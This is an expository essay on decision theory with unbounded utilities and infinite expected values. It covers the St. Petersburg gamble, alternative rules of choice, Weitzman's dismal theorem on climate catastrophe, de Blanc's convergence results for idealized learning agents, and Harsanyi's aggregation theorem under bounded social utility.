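This approach violates the continuity axiom. For a mixture of a St. Petersburg ticket and 1 unit to be exactly as good as a certain 2 units, the chance of getting the ticket would have to be 1/(L − 1), which is infinitely small. Ord thinks it is reasonable either to give up the axiom or to reword it to allow infinitely small probabilities.

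Some pairs of lists also keep overtaking each other. Ranking them requires an ultrafilter, a rule for which sets of positions matter, and nobody can fully specify one. Ord therefore counts one option as definitely better only if it is better under every ultrafilter. This leaves some pairs unranked, including Petrograd and St. Petersburg. Petrograd's running total is usually ahead by almost 1. But at positions 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, St. Petersburg is slightly ahead, because its total already includes a prize whose Petrograd counterpart is one unit larger and so isn't counted until the next position. Petrograd gives a larger prize whatever happens, so failing to rank it higher is a serious fault in the method.

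Ord suggests a promising repair, adding up the results from worst to best by probability, much as Meacham does. The Petrograd gamble is then ahead of the St. Petersburg gamble at every stage. But the need for a repair shows that the value of a gamble depends on how we organize the sum. If we add up the St. Petersburg gamble toss by toss, we get ω instead of L.

In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) argue that no new kind of number can give the correct value of the St. Petersburg gamble, because no sure outcome, finite or infinite, is exactly as good as the gamble. Ord's theory implies that someone should be indifferent between the gamble and a sure outcome worth L, even though she knows she would regret the exchange. Ord concludes that we probably have to give up this form of the sure-thing principle when infinities are involved, and admits that this is a drawback.

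In *Surreal Decisions*, Chen and Rubio (2020) use the surreal numbers, another system with infinite and infinitely small numbers. This lets them explain why a coin toss between an infinite prize and 10,000 units is better than one between the same infinite prize and nothing. If the infinite prize is worth ω, the first toss is worth ½ω + 5,000 and the second is worth ½ω. They also restate continuity to allow surreal probabilities. But their theory so far covers only finitely many states, so it doesn't apply to the St. Petersburg gamble.

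### Dominance against an uncertain background

*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2018) replaces expected utility with the rule that one option is rationally better than another only if it stochastically dominates it. This rule seems much too weak. If Safe adds one happy life for certain and Risky has a 10% chance of adding twenty, neither dominates the other, so neither is rationally better under the rule, although Risky adds twice as many lives on average.

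Tarsney shows that background uncertainty can change this. Someone who cares about the total value in the world doesn't know how much value there will be apart from her choice. She is therefore choosing between two uncertain totals, and one total can dominate the other even if neither option dominates the other by itself.

For example, suppose the background is independent of her choice and follows a Cauchy distribution with a width of 1,000 lives. Safe makes the difference between missing and reaching a target total if the background falls short of it by no more than one life. Risky makes the difference if the background falls short by no more than twenty lives and the gamble succeeds. The distribution is so spread out that, for any target, a shortfall of up to twenty lives is almost twenty times as likely as a shortfall of up to one. So whatever the target, Risky is more likely than Safe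 to reach it if the gamble's chance of success is above about 5.05%, which is close to the 5% it must exceed for Risky to have the higher expectation.

| Lives Risky adds if it succeeds | Chance needed for a higher expectation | Chance needed for dominance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 5.05% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.07% |
| even more | ever closer to zero | 0.07% |

For modest prizes, dominance and expected value almost agree. But Risky cannot dominate Safe if its chance of success is below about 0.07%, however large the prize. A larger prize helps only by covering larger shortfalls, and a prize of a million lives already covers nearly all of them. So a person can rationally take or refuse a tiny chance of an enormous prize. She can also rationally accept or refuse the St. Petersburg gamble when playing it means giving up a large enough sure sum. The threshold depends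 on how uncertain she is, and falls below one in a billion if the background has a width of a billion lives.

The tails of the background also matter. If the background were normally distributed, Risky would never dominate Safe, however wide the distribution. For a target far below the mean, the normal curve is so steep that when the background falls short, it almost always does so by less than one life, so Safe has the better chance of reaching the target. Tarsney's rule doesn't need thin tails, but it agrees with expected value in ordinary cases only if the background's tails are fairly heavy.

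It also leaves many seemingly easy choices undecided. For example, someone facing the Cauchy background above might have to choose between saving one life for certain and a 0.05% chance of saving a million. The gamble saves 500 lives on average, but neither option dominates the other, so the rule doesn't rank them. Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls it absurd to leave such comparisons undefined, and would rather use dominance as a backup when expected values fail.

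### Ignoring small probabilities

Nicolaus Bernoulli's idea of treating very small probabilities as zero would also change the rule. The French naturalist Buffon proposed a threshold in 1777. He noted that a healthy man of 56 ignores the chance that he will die within a day, which mortality tables put at about 1 in 10,000, and concluded that we may disregard any probability that small. Only the first thirteen tosses of the St. Petersburg gamble then count, so it is worth about 13 units. But Buffon relied only on what people ignore, and they might be wrong to ignore it.

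A fixed cut-off also makes choices depend on how we divide up the outcomes. Suppose a shortcut carries a one-in-6,000 risk of death, which is above Buffon's threshold. If we count death in an odd-numbered minute and death in an even-numbered minute as separate outcomes, each has a probability of one in 12,000, and we would ignore both. We could avoid this by grouping equally good outcomes together, but then in a lottery with 20,000 equally likely prizes, all slightly different in value, we would ignore every prize. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with a shuffled deck of cards, where each order has a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10^67 but one of them must occur.

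Small risks can also add up. Someone who ignores a one-in-20,000 risk of death will accept it for a dollar. If she does this 20,000 times, she has a 63% chance of dying. Nicholas Smith, who defended a modern version of the idea in 2014, therefore lets the threshold for ignoring a probability vary from one decision to another. He argues that no rule for practical decisions can require infinite precision, so for each decision there must be some probability small enough to ignore. He also adjusts the remaining probabilities so that they still add up to 1.

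This argument shows at most that someone may ignore small probabilities, so someone who prefers to count them may still pay a fortune for a St. Petersburg ticket. Yoaav Isaacs raised a more serious objection in 2016. He proved that Smith's principle, even with its flexible threshold, sometimes leads an agent to take arbitrarily large risks for arbitrarily small rewards when combined with a consistency principle that Smith also accepts.

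Lara Buchak's theory reduces the weight of small probabilities without ignoring them. In one version, we take each prize and square the probability of winning at least that much. The St. Petersburg gamble is then worth 3 units. But if the prizes are 4, 16, 64 and so on, its value is infinite again, so Buchak also needs a threshold below which probabilities make no difference. She also has to give up the independence axiom, even for gambles with finitely many outcomes.

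### What the wider rules buy

Changing the rule of choice lets someone keep unbounded utilities without assuming that all her options have thin tails. Some of these rules don't rank every pair of gambles, but that may not be a further disadvantage. Someone who ranks only gambles with finite expectations already has incomplete preferences, and she can add Colyvan's or Meacham's comparisons without giving up any of her own.

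Independence is harder to keep when there are infinitely many possible results. In an example from Russell and Isaacs, Lin owns a St. Petersburg ticket and sees an offer to exchange it for another one, which depends on a different coin, plus $100. She pays $50 to travel there, but learns on arrival that the other ticket has won only $16. Her own ticket is still worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the other ticket had won.

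Lin violates the countable sure-thing principle, which extends independence to infinite lists of cases. Meacham's theory gives her exactly these preferences if her utility is proportional to money. Tarsney's rule also favours the trip if she plans to trade, because a St. Petersburg ticket plus $50 dominates a ticket alone. But once she knows the other ticket has won $16, neither option dominates, so the rule allows her either to go through with the trade, which avoids a certain loss, or to go home.

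## Whether extreme outcomes are improbable enough

If every option a person actually faces has a finite expected utility, she needs no wider rule of choice. Even with unbounded utilities, she could maximize expected utility and treat St. Petersburg tickets as a curiosity. Whether she can do this depends on how fast probability falls as the stakes rise, and on whether she has good reason to believe that it falls fast enough.

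### How infinite expectations spread

Hájek and Smithson's choice between pizza and Chinese food showed that a tiny chance of a strange gamble can spoil an ordinary decision. With a St. Petersburg gamble, the trouble comes from prizes very far along the sequence. If the chance of playing is one in a million, each prize adds a millionth of a unit of expected utility, so the first million prizes add only one unit, and the largest of them is 2^1,000,000 units. If the prizes instead grow as 4, 16, 64 and so on, with the same probabilities, every prize from the twentieth onwards adds more than one unit.

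One argument that a rational person must give such gambles some probability is that she should never be certain that something possible won't happen. Wilkinson doubts this argument in *The unexpected value of the future*. She might know a physical law that rules the gamble out. He also points out that giving some probability to every outcome is different from giving some probability to every distribution over outcomes. For example, if her beliefs about value follow a normal distribution, she thinks value could exceed any level, but her expectation is finite.

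The example shows that a person's expected utility can be infinite even if they consider such gambles very unlikely, but it doesn't prove that anyone's expected utility is infinite.

### How ignorance makes tails heavier

Heavy tails can also arise without strange gambles. As we saw, a normal distribution can become a Cauchy distribution if its standard deviation is uncertain in a particular way. Ordinary statistical estimation produces a milder version of this effect.

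Suppose someone knows the mean of a normally distributed quantity but has to estimate its standard deviation from n independent observations. She starts with a standard prior that favours no scale over any other. Her prediction for the next observation then follows a Student t distribution with n degrees of freedom. If x is the distance from the mean, in units of the estimated standard deviation, its density is proportional to

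(1 + x²/n)^(−(n+1)/2)

This happens because she averages over bell curves of many widths. The very wide curves are improbable, but they account for nearly all the probability far from the centre.

| Distance above the mean | Chance of a higher value, standard deviation known | After 100 observations | After 10 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | about 1 in 800,000 | about 1 in 3,700 |
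| 10 | about 1 in 10^23 | about 1 in 2 × 10^16 | about 1 in 1.3 million |

More observations bring the distribution closer to normal, but its far tail never becomes thin. After ten observations, each doubling of the distance from the center eventually divides the probability by only about 2^10, or 1,024.

How much this matters depends on the utility function. The average of the mth power of the distance is finite only if m is less than n. Someone whose utility is proportional to the quantity therefore needs two observations for a finite expectation, and someone whose utility grows with its square needs three. But if utility grows like e^(ax), with a > 0, no number of observations is enough, because an exponential eventually outgrows any power. With a known standard deviation, this utility function always has a finite expectation.

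This affects people who count every life equally. Suppose the logarithm of the future population is normally distributed. The expected population is then finite if the standard deviation is known, as in our earlier example, but infinite if someone has to estimate it as described here.

### A theorem about climate damage

The economist Martin Weitzman based an argument about climate policy on this effect. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he credits John Geweke with first describing it, in 2001, for the utility functions economists normally use.

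These functions have constant relative risk aversion, η, which means that at consumption C, an extra unit of consumption adds utility in proportion to C^(−η). Weitzman thought 2 was a plausible value for η. With η = 2, utility is −1/C, which never rises above zero but falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, so the problem is unlimited losses.

He compared the present with a period about two centuries away. Present consumption is 1, future consumption after climate damage is C, and Y is the logarithm of C. He asked how much society should give up now to gain one certain extra unit of consumption in the future. The answer is

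β × E[C^(−η)] = β × E[e^(−ηY)]

where β is a discount factor that gives the future less weight. If Y is normally distributed with mean μ and a known standard deviation s, this price is finite, for the same reason that exponential utility has a finite expectation. If s is unknown and society must estimate it from data, Y follows a Student t distribution and the price is infinite.

Weitzman's result, which he called the dismal theorem, covers many other distributions. He wrote Y as μ + sZ, where Z can have almost any shape, including one with strict limits that would rule out unlimited catastrophe if s were known. The prior probability of a large scale s falls in proportion to s^(−k). To keep the price finite, he put a floor, D, under consumption. By the theorem, the price rises without limit as D approaches zero, for any k, however large, and any number of observations.

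In the proof, the probability density of a large s after n observations falls roughly like s^(−(n+k)), while the value of an extra unit of consumption at an outcome z standard deviations below the mean grows like e^(ηzs). If the floor is low enough, this exponential growth always outweighs the fall in probability.

Weitzman tied the floor to the value of a statistical life, which measures how much extra consumption people want in return for a small risk of death. If η is 2, the floor is about 1% of present consumption when this value is 100 times a person's annual consumption, and about 0.1% when it is 1,000 times. He thought the corresponding value for civilization would be far higher than 100 times annual consumption, but he had no good way to measure it.

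The order of the two limits matters. Enough data will bring the price as close as we like to its true value if the floor is fixed, but for any fixed amount of data, a low enough floor will make the price as high as we like. Weitzman didn't think that removing the infinity solved the problem, because the answer would still depend on a bound that nobody understands well.

For climate change, he averaged the upper tails of 22 published studies of how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles, and allowed for greenhouse gases that warming itself releases. He then assumed a 5% chance of more than 10°C of eventual warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these numbers wildly uncertain, but the theorem doesn't depend on them.

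### Looking for the heavy tail

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions and that nobody had shown climate change meets them. He first objected that someone with Weitzman's utility function would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that might destroy everything, even if the probability of a collision were 10^(−1,000,000). Nordhaus thought it more realistic to treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

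Nordhaus also argued that we can estimate an upper limit on warming. In an Antarctic ice core covering 400,000 years, temperature and carbon dioxide rise and fall together. Warming itself releases carbon dioxide, so this correlation overstates how much carbon dioxide warms the planet. Nordhaus therefore used it to set an upper limit of about 12°C for each doubling of carbon dioxide. He added that Weitzman shouldn't have averaged the upper tails of separate studies, because combining independent studies should reduce the uncertainty. But Weitzman had already considered a limit on warming. He thought the loss of welfare would still be practically unlimited, because nobody knows how much damage such temperatures would do.

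Nordhaus then looked for heavy tails in economic history by examining changes in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by at least 15% in 11% of the periods and by more than half in 1.1%. He fitted a power law, in which the chance that output falls to a fraction c of its earlier level is proportional to c^a, and estimated a at 4.2 for all the disasters. He calculated that with an exponent of 3, the dismal theorem would hold only if relative risk aversion were at least 4, which is more than economists normally observe.

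This is useful evidence against Weitzman's distribution, under which the chance of near-total collapse falls more slowly than any power of c. But it is less reassuring than Nordhaus suggests. If a is the exponent of the cumulative probability, as it is in his graph, the threshold for an exponent of 3 is 3, not 4. For declines of more than 70%, he estimates a at 2.4, with a standard error of at least 0.75, so the data can't rule out that a is below 2, Weitzman's value for risk aversion. The most extreme observations all come from Liberia, and a single country in crisis can trade with the rest of the world or get help from it, which wouldn't be possible in a global collapse.

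Nordhaus made another objection that doesn't depend on data, which is that the theorem doesn't compare policies. If no policy could prevent the worst asteroid impacts, those impacts might make expected utility infinitely low without affecting what we should do. This objection helps only if the infinite parts of the options match, which Colyvan's method of comparing options state by state also requires.

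Weitzman and Nordhaus ended up closer in their views than their first papers suggest. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to his particular formulation. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, concluded that tail events need careful analysis and that there is no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies.

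### Putting a bound on the damage

Arrow and Priebsch (2014), in *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy*, saw two ways to prevent infinite expected utility: excluding heavy-tailed gambles or bounding the utility function. They chose to bound it both above and below.

Utility cannot have both a lower and an upper limit if relative risk aversion, η, is constant. It has a lower limit only if η is less than 1, and an upper limit only if η is greater than 1. For utility to have both, relative risk aversion has to rise with consumption, as Arrow suggested in 1965. For example, the relative risk aversion of the function C/(C + k) rises from 0 towards 2.

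A bound on utility isn't enough to escape the dismal theorem, because the theorem concerns the value of an extra unit of consumption. If utility is the square root of consumption, for example, it can't fall below zero, but the value of an extra unit grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Arrow and Priebsch point out that this happens whenever relative risk aversion stays above zero at zero consumption. If utility is C/(C + k), an extra unit is worth at most (1 + 1/k)² times as much as it is now, even at zero consumption, so its price is always finite.

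It still depends heavily on k. An extra unit can be worth at most 4 times what it is worth now if k is 1, 121 times if k is 0.1 and 10,201 times if k is 0.01. All three functions are bounded, but a society worried mainly about total collapse would spend very different amounts under each.

The same problem arises with Weitzman's floor. Suppose η is 2 and the logarithm of consumption has the kind of tail that ten observations leave, so that going twice as far down divides the probability by 1,024.

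| Floor, as a share of present consumption | Worth of an extra unit at the floor (now = 1) | Chance of falling that far, relative to the first row | Worth × chance, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 1/58 | 1.7 |
| 0.01% | 100 million | 1/1,024 | 9.8 |
| 0.0001% | 1 trillion | 1/59,049 | about 1,700 |

Before discounting, a one-in-a-billion chance of losing 99% of consumption adds about 0.00001 to the price in the first row and 0.017 in the last, and neither amount would change policy much. A one-in-a-thousand chance adds 10 in the first row and about 17,000 in the last. So the exact position of the bound matters a great deal unless catastrophe is very improbable.

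A bound also makes the total chance of serious damage more important than the shape of the tail. When k is 0.1, a 3% chance of losing 99% of consumption adds 3 to the price, because an extra unit of consumption would then be worth 100 times as much as it is now. A 1% chance of losing even more than that adds at most 1.21, however heavy the tail. A thin-tailed distribution can therefore justify more spending than a heavy-tailed one.

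### Every hypothesis a program can describe

Peter de Blanc, a mathematician, considered an agent that starts with almost no knowledge of its environment and assigns a nonzero probability to every hypothesis a computer program could describe. AIXI, a theoretical design for an ideal learning agent, works this way.

de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, represented the environment as an unknown function that turns each whole number the agent enters into another whole number. The agent has tried finitely many inputs. Its hypotheses include every computable function that fits the results, and it assigns utilities to outputs. He also assumed a computable floor under the probabilities. This means that a program can take the description of any hypothesis and calculate some positive number that the hypothesis's probability doesn't fall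 below. A prior that halves the probability for each extra symbol in a description meets this condition.

If the agent's utility function is computable, its expected utilities converge if and only if the function is bounded. If the function is unbounded, every input the agent hasn't tried has an undefined expected utility.

A short description can specify an enormous number. Writing 10^(10^10) takes only a few more symbols than writing 10^10. A prior based on description length might therefore make the larger number only a thousand times less probable, even though it is larger by a factor with almost ten billion digits.

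To prove this for every computable floor, de Blanc needed a function that grows faster than any computable function. We can number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs prints before it stops. Suppose some computable function f were at least as large as B(n) for every n. We could then write a program that looks up its own number, p, and prints f(p) + 1. B(p) would be at least f(p) + 1, which contradicts the assumption. If B exceeded f for only finitely many n, we could add a constant to f to get a computable function at least as large as B everywhere, which we have just shown is impossible. So B exceeds every computable function infinitely often.

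For the nth program, there is a hypothesis that the environment fits all the observations so far, then gives an output whose utility is at least as far from zero as the number the program prints. Such an output exists because utility is unbounded, and a computer can find it by searching. The hypothesis therefore has a probability of at least 1/q(n), where q is a computable function. Since B(n) exceeds q(n) infinitely often, infinitely many hypotheses have a probability times utility of at least 1 in absolute value, so the sum of these products can't converge.

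The theorem applies only to lists of hypotheses that include every computable function that fits the data. For any finite set of data, some of these functions fit it and then do something completely different. One reader proposed a counterexample using a chosen list, in which utilities grow more slowly than probabilities fall. If the utilities are 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the probabilities are 2/3, 2/9, 2/27 and so on, the expected utility is 4. The reader withdrew the example after accepting that the list can't be chosen.

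Another suggestion is to divide each hypothesis's probability by its utility, a penalty similar to the leverage penalty. This avoids the theorem because the resulting probabilities have no computable floor. Some programs never stop, and no general method can identify them all, so we can't always calculate how large the penalty should be. Someone who thinks that beliefs needn't have a computable floor can therefore reject de Blanc's conclusion, but she then needs a prior that depends on a hypothesis's stakes as well as its complexity.

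*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that acts and observes forever. Utility now depends on the agent's entire endless sequence of perceptions. It doesn't have to be computable, but it has to be computably unbounded, which means that a program can search finite beginnings of the sequence and, for any given level of gain or loss, find one that guarantees utility beyond it. If this holds only for gains, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If it holds for both gains and losses, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

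de Blanc listed several ways out. The agent could care about something other than its perceptions, as people care about their families and not just about seeing them. It could have an uncomputable utility function, or consider fewer hypotheses. He thought that a bounded utility function might be the simplest solution. The first of these is important for human decisions, since the 2009 theorem doesn't cover someone who values the lives of people she will never observe. De Blanc thought that the argument might extend to some such cases, but he didn't prove it.

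### Ordinary actions with extreme outcomes

A similar argument applies to ordinary decisions. We can plot all the possible outcomes of a donation to a charity that provides malaria nets, with less probable outcomes further to the right and better outcomes higher up. The likely outcomes are close together on the left, and differ by a few lives saved or lost. In some outcomes further right, a child saved from malaria grows up to prevent or start a war. Outcomes even further right are fantastic, with 10^(10^10) lives at stake.

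If the possible gains and losses grow more slowly than their probabilities shrink, we can ignore the very improbable outcomes. But if they grow faster, the expected value swings between large gains and large losses as we include more outcomes. This can happen even if most strange possibilities are neither very good nor very bad, because a single extreme one can outweigh all the others.

If fantastic outcomes were equally likely whatever we did, they would cancel out when we compared our options, but even a tiny difference in probability can leave a huge difference in expected value. Suppose two donations have chances of 1/10^100 and 1/(10^100 + 1) of saving 10^1,000 lives. The chances differ by only about 1/10^200, but the first donation saves about 10^800 more lives in expectation.

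The probabilities of extreme outcomes might fall faster than their utilities grow. One argument against this imagines a stranger who claims he can save an enormous number of people in another universe. If he took someone on a long tour of it, she might eventually believe him rather than conclude that her experiences were random noise. Random noise would produce a tour containing a trillion bits of information with a probability of 1 in 2^(10^12). So her initial probability for his claim must be at least that fraction of the probability she gives to noise, and he can easily name a number of people large enough to make up for how small it is. However, the tour might convince her only that the stranger can travel between universes. She could still doubt the number of people, since he can't show her all of them. The argument is strong against someone who says that no evidence could persuade her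 of anything so strange, but it doesn't prove that her probabilities fall too slowly.

### The value of humanity's future

Wilkinson offers a more realistic reason to expect heavy tails. He considers someone who cares equally about all lives, whenever they occur, and wants to maximize their expected total value. We have almost no evidence about what will happen after some point in the distant future, so he suggests a simple model of it, which he calls very speculative.

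Life might spread to places so far apart that disasters in one can't reach the others. The expansion of the universe would eventually make contact between them physically impossible. In each period, every isolated cluster of life has some chance of dying out and at least an equal chance of founding a new one. The total value of the future is roughly proportional to the sum of the clusters' lifespans.

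Suppose there is one cluster at first, and each cluster has a 1% chance per year of dying out and a 1% chance per year of founding a new one. The probability that any clusters remain after t years is about 1/(1 + 0.01t), so extinction is certain in the long run.

| Years | Chance that any cluster survives | Average number of clusters if any survive | Expected number of clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
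| 100 | 50% | 2 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 101 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 10,001 | 1 |

Each year therefore adds one expected year of existence for a cluster, and there is no last year, so the expected total is infinite. If life in these clusters might be either good or miserable on average, the expected value of the future is undefined. Wilkinson replaces this model with a simpler distribution that has the same kind of tail. Its chance of exceeding a value v shrinks like 1/√v, even more slowly than in the Cauchy distribution. Someone who maximizes expected value then can't rank any two options, even two breakfast cereals, or call them equally good.

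One objection is that growth must stop eventually. Wilkinson replies that we don't know this, and that even a small chance of unlimited growth is enough for the mean not to exist. A second objection is that a disaster might strike every cluster at once. If the annual risk of this is one in a million, the expected total in our example is only about a million cluster-years. But Wilkinson thinks we should give some probability to such disasters being impossible, which makes the expected total infinite again. It is also infinite for someone who gives no probability to a risk of exactly zero but thinks every annual risk between zero and one in a million is equally likely.

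A third objection is that our descendants will probably try to make their lives good. This makes gains more likely than losses, but the mean is still undefined as long as misery remains possible on the same scale. Wilkinson himself responds by looking for a stronger rule of choice, and he mentions risk aversion as another possible solution.

His argument depends on giving some probability to a future with no limit on growth. This assumption is easier to accept than a chance of playing the Pasadena gamble, but it goes far beyond our evidence. To reject it on the grounds that the accessible universe can support only a limited amount of life, someone would have to be completely certain of that limit.

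### What a defender of thin tails can say

A defender of unbounded utility can question how much ignorance these arguments assume. Weitzman's prior gives some weight to every scale, however large, and de Blanc's agent takes every computable hypothesis seriously. Real scientists seldom start with so little knowledge. Nordhaus notes that much of what we know about the climate comes from physical principles, and a physicist may have good reason to rule out scales above some level. If the standard deviation of a normal distribution can't exceed some fixed number, even exponential utility has a finite expectation.

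She can also dismiss hypotheses whose only merit is that nobody has disproved them, such as that the laws of physics will fail next Tuesday and leave 10^(10^10) people in need of rescue. But if she gives them exactly zero probability, no ordinary evidence can make her reconsider. If she gives them small positive probabilities instead, those probabilities must fall fast enough, as the stakes grow, for her particular utility function. Weitzman accepts that the price of future consumption can be finite if the prior falls very fast, but points out that the price then depends on the prior.

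More data can't settle whether extreme outcomes are improbable enough to keep expected utility finite. Suppose someone's beliefs have thin tails and give her a finite expected utility. If she adds a one-in-10^100 chance of a St. Petersburg gamble, her predictions about anything she could measure are almost unchanged, but her expected utility becomes infinite. Economic records and ice cores can show how often moderately extreme events occur, but not how quickly probability falls beyond the most extreme event observed. This evidence doesn't prove that the tails are heavy, and a defender of unbounded utility can reasonably believe they are thin, but she has to base that belief on physical theory or her prior. An agent with bounded utilities has a finite expected utility without any such belief.

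## What a bound does when the good of many people is added up

An agent who wants a bounded utility function but cares about many people can either limit how much each person contributes and add up the contributions, or limit the total. A theorem John Harsanyi published in 1955 makes this choice hard, because it gives conditions under which overall good has to be a sum of individual contributions.

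### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's theorem has three premises. The first is that, for each person, the ranking of gambles by how good they are for that person obeys the axioms of expected utility theory. The second is that the ranking by how good they are overall obeys the same axioms. The third, ex ante Pareto, is that if one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. (*Ex ante* means that we judge the gambles before anyone knows how they turn out.) He concluded that we can choose a utility scale for each person so that one gamble is better overall exactly when the sum of everyone's expected utilities is higher.

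*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof that needs very little mathematics. Suppose Ann and Bob are the only people. On each person's own scale, their worst outcome has utility 0 and their best has utility 1. The overall score is 0 if both get their worst outcomes and 1 if both get their best. We want to find x, the overall score when Ann gets an outcome with utility a and Bob gets one with utility b.

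Consider two gambles on a coin toss. In the first, Ann and Bob both get these things on heads and their worst outcomes on tails. In the second, Ann gets hers on heads and Bob gets his on tails, and the other person gets their worst outcome each time. Ann has the same chances in both gambles, and so does Bob, so by ex ante Pareto the gambles are equally good overall. The first has an expected score of x/2. The second has an expected score of half the sum of the scores for benefiting Ann alone and benefiting Bob alone. The two expected scores must be equal, so x is that sum.

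When Bob gets his worst outcome either way, ex ante Pareto makes the overall ranking follow Ann's, so the score of benefiting Ann alone is a multiplied by some fixed weight. The same is true of Bob, which gives

x = (Ann's weight × a) + (Bob's weight × b)

If it makes no difference who has which level of welfare, we can use the same utility function for everyone and give everyone the same weight.

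Harsanyi's theorem adds up utilities, which need not be proportional to welfare. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their welfare. Two people with 5 units each have a total utility of about 4.5, while one person with 10 units and another with none have a total of about 3.2. The first outcome is better, although the total welfare is the same. Ranking outcomes this way is called prioritarianism, because it gives extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. For this reason, the economist Amartya Sen objected that the theorem doesn't support utilitarianism by itself. To get utilitarianism, we also have to assume that a gamble is better for someone exactly when it gives them more expected welfare.

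### Bounding each person or bounding the total

If no life can have a utility above 1, the total for n people is at most n. But if the number of people has no limit, neither does the total. A gamble that creates 2^k people with excellent lives with probability 1/2^k, for every positive whole number k, then still has infinite expected utility. A bound on each person's utility can stop someone from staking her own life on a tiny chance of an enormously long one, but it doesn't stop her from giving up the certainty of a thousand good lives for a tiny chance of creating far more.

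If the population is fixed, total utility has a limit, but the limit may be too high to make much difference. With eight billion people, a one-in-a-billion chance of giving everyone a full unit of utility is as good as giving eight people a full unit for certain.

To avoid fanaticism about large populations, a utilitarian has to make social utility a bounded function of total welfare. *Utilitarianism is irrational or self-undermining* suggests the arctangent, which always rises but stays between about −1.57 and 1.57. Outcomes with more total welfare are still better, but each extra unit of welfare eventually adds less and less to social utility.

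Limiting how bad the total can be has strange effects too. Suppose a coin toss creates a vast number of miserable lives on heads and gives one person a lollipop on tails. If social utility on heads is already close enough to its lower limit, adding vastly more miserable lives on heads and a second lollipop on tails would make the gamble better.

### An offer that everyone would accept

Bounding the total also conflicts with ex ante Pareto. Suppose social utility is W/(W + 100), where W is total welfare, and only 100 people exist. Option A gives each of them 1 unit of welfare for certain. Option B gives each of them 2.2 units if a single coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails.

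If people care only about their expected welfare, they all prefer B, which gives each person 1.1 units on average. Under A, total welfare is 100 and social utility is 0.50. Under B, total welfare is 220 on heads, with a social utility of 0.69, and 0 on tails, so expected social utility is about 0.34. A is therefore better overall, although it is worse for every person.

Kosonen argues that if outcomes are better when they contain more total welfare, and total welfare can be arbitrarily large, a society with a bounded utility function must sometimes prefer gambles that are worse for some people and better for nobody. This happens because a bounded function can't be proportional to total welfare.

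One reply is that people may be cautious about their own welfare. Suppose each person in the example has utility w/(w + 1), where w is their own welfare. Each person then values A at 0.50 and B at about 0.34, which are the same as society's values, so everyone agrees that A is better.

However, this agreement holds only if there is nobody else. We can add a large population that the choice doesn't affect. In the last two rows of the table, these people's welfare depends on the same coin as option B.

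| Total welfare of unaffected people | Social utility of A | Social utility of B | Better overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.344 | A |
| 1,000 for certain | 0.91667 | 0.91667 | equal |
| 10,000 for certain | 0.990196 | 0.990205 | B |
| 10,000 on heads, 0 on tails | 0.745 | 0.495 | A |
| 0 on heads, 10,000 on tails | 0.745 | 0.839 | B |

The prospects of the 100 people are the same in every row, and the choice makes no difference to anyone else. So if the 100 people prefer B, ex ante Pareto requires society to choose B in every row, and society's choices in the first and fourth rows violate it. If they prefer A, the choices in the third and fifth rows violate it. If they are indifferent, every row except the second violates it. All these violations could be avoided only if people's attitudes to their own gambles depended on how strangers are doing. The argument from separability used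 this same sensitivity to unaffected people in favour of fanaticism.

With a large and secure population, the overall ranking is almost neutral about small risks, so in the third row it matches the preferences of people who care only about their expected welfare. This holds only while the gamble is small compared with the welfare elsewhere. If we made the same offer to more than 918 people, with 10,000 units elsewhere, A would be better overall again.

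### Why another bounded function doesn't help

The conflict doesn't depend on the formula W/(W + 100). Suppose total welfare can be arbitrarily high and arbitrarily low, and Ann can take a coin toss that raises her welfare by one unit on heads and lowers it by one unit on tails. If the toss is at least as good for her as nothing, ex ante Pareto implies that it is at least as good overall, however much welfare other people have. This requires each extra unit of total welfare to add at least as much social utility as the unit before. If one unit adds 0.01, every hundred units after it add at least 1, so social utility has no upper limit.

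If the toss is instead no better for Ann than nothing, the same reasoning shows that each further unit we take away must reduce social utility by at least as much as the last one did, so social utility has no lower limit. Ann must take one view or the other if she can compare the two options. So a social utility function with both an upper and a lower limit will conflict with her attitude to risk in some cases, whatever that attitude is.

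This proof doesn't apply if total welfare can't be negative. In that case, one bounded function nearly avoids the conflict. Suppose social utility is 1 − (½)^W, which is Russell's halving function with 1 added to every utility. As we saw, a known background never changes how this function ranks the options. So if Ann's own utility is 1 − (½)^w, both functions rank all gambles that affect only her the same way, as long as everyone else's welfare is known.

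Ann's preference and the social ranking can still disagree if it isn't known how much other people will have. Ann can have 1 unit for certain, which has a utility of 0.5 for her, or a 60% chance of 3 units, which has an expected utility of 0.525. She prefers the gamble. Now suppose other people will have 10 units if her gamble would succeed and none if it would fail, whichever option she takes. Expected social utility is about 0.80 if she takes the certain unit and 0.60 if she gambles. The gamble is worse overall because Ann would win only when other people already have plenty.

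### Giving up ex ante Pareto

Defenders of a bounded total can instead reject ex ante Pareto. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite several philosophers and economists who accept a Pareto principle for outcomes that are certain but not for gambles. Someone who takes this view can say that a gamble's value depends only on the outcomes it might lead to, and that option B has a 50% chance of leaving all 100 people with nothing.

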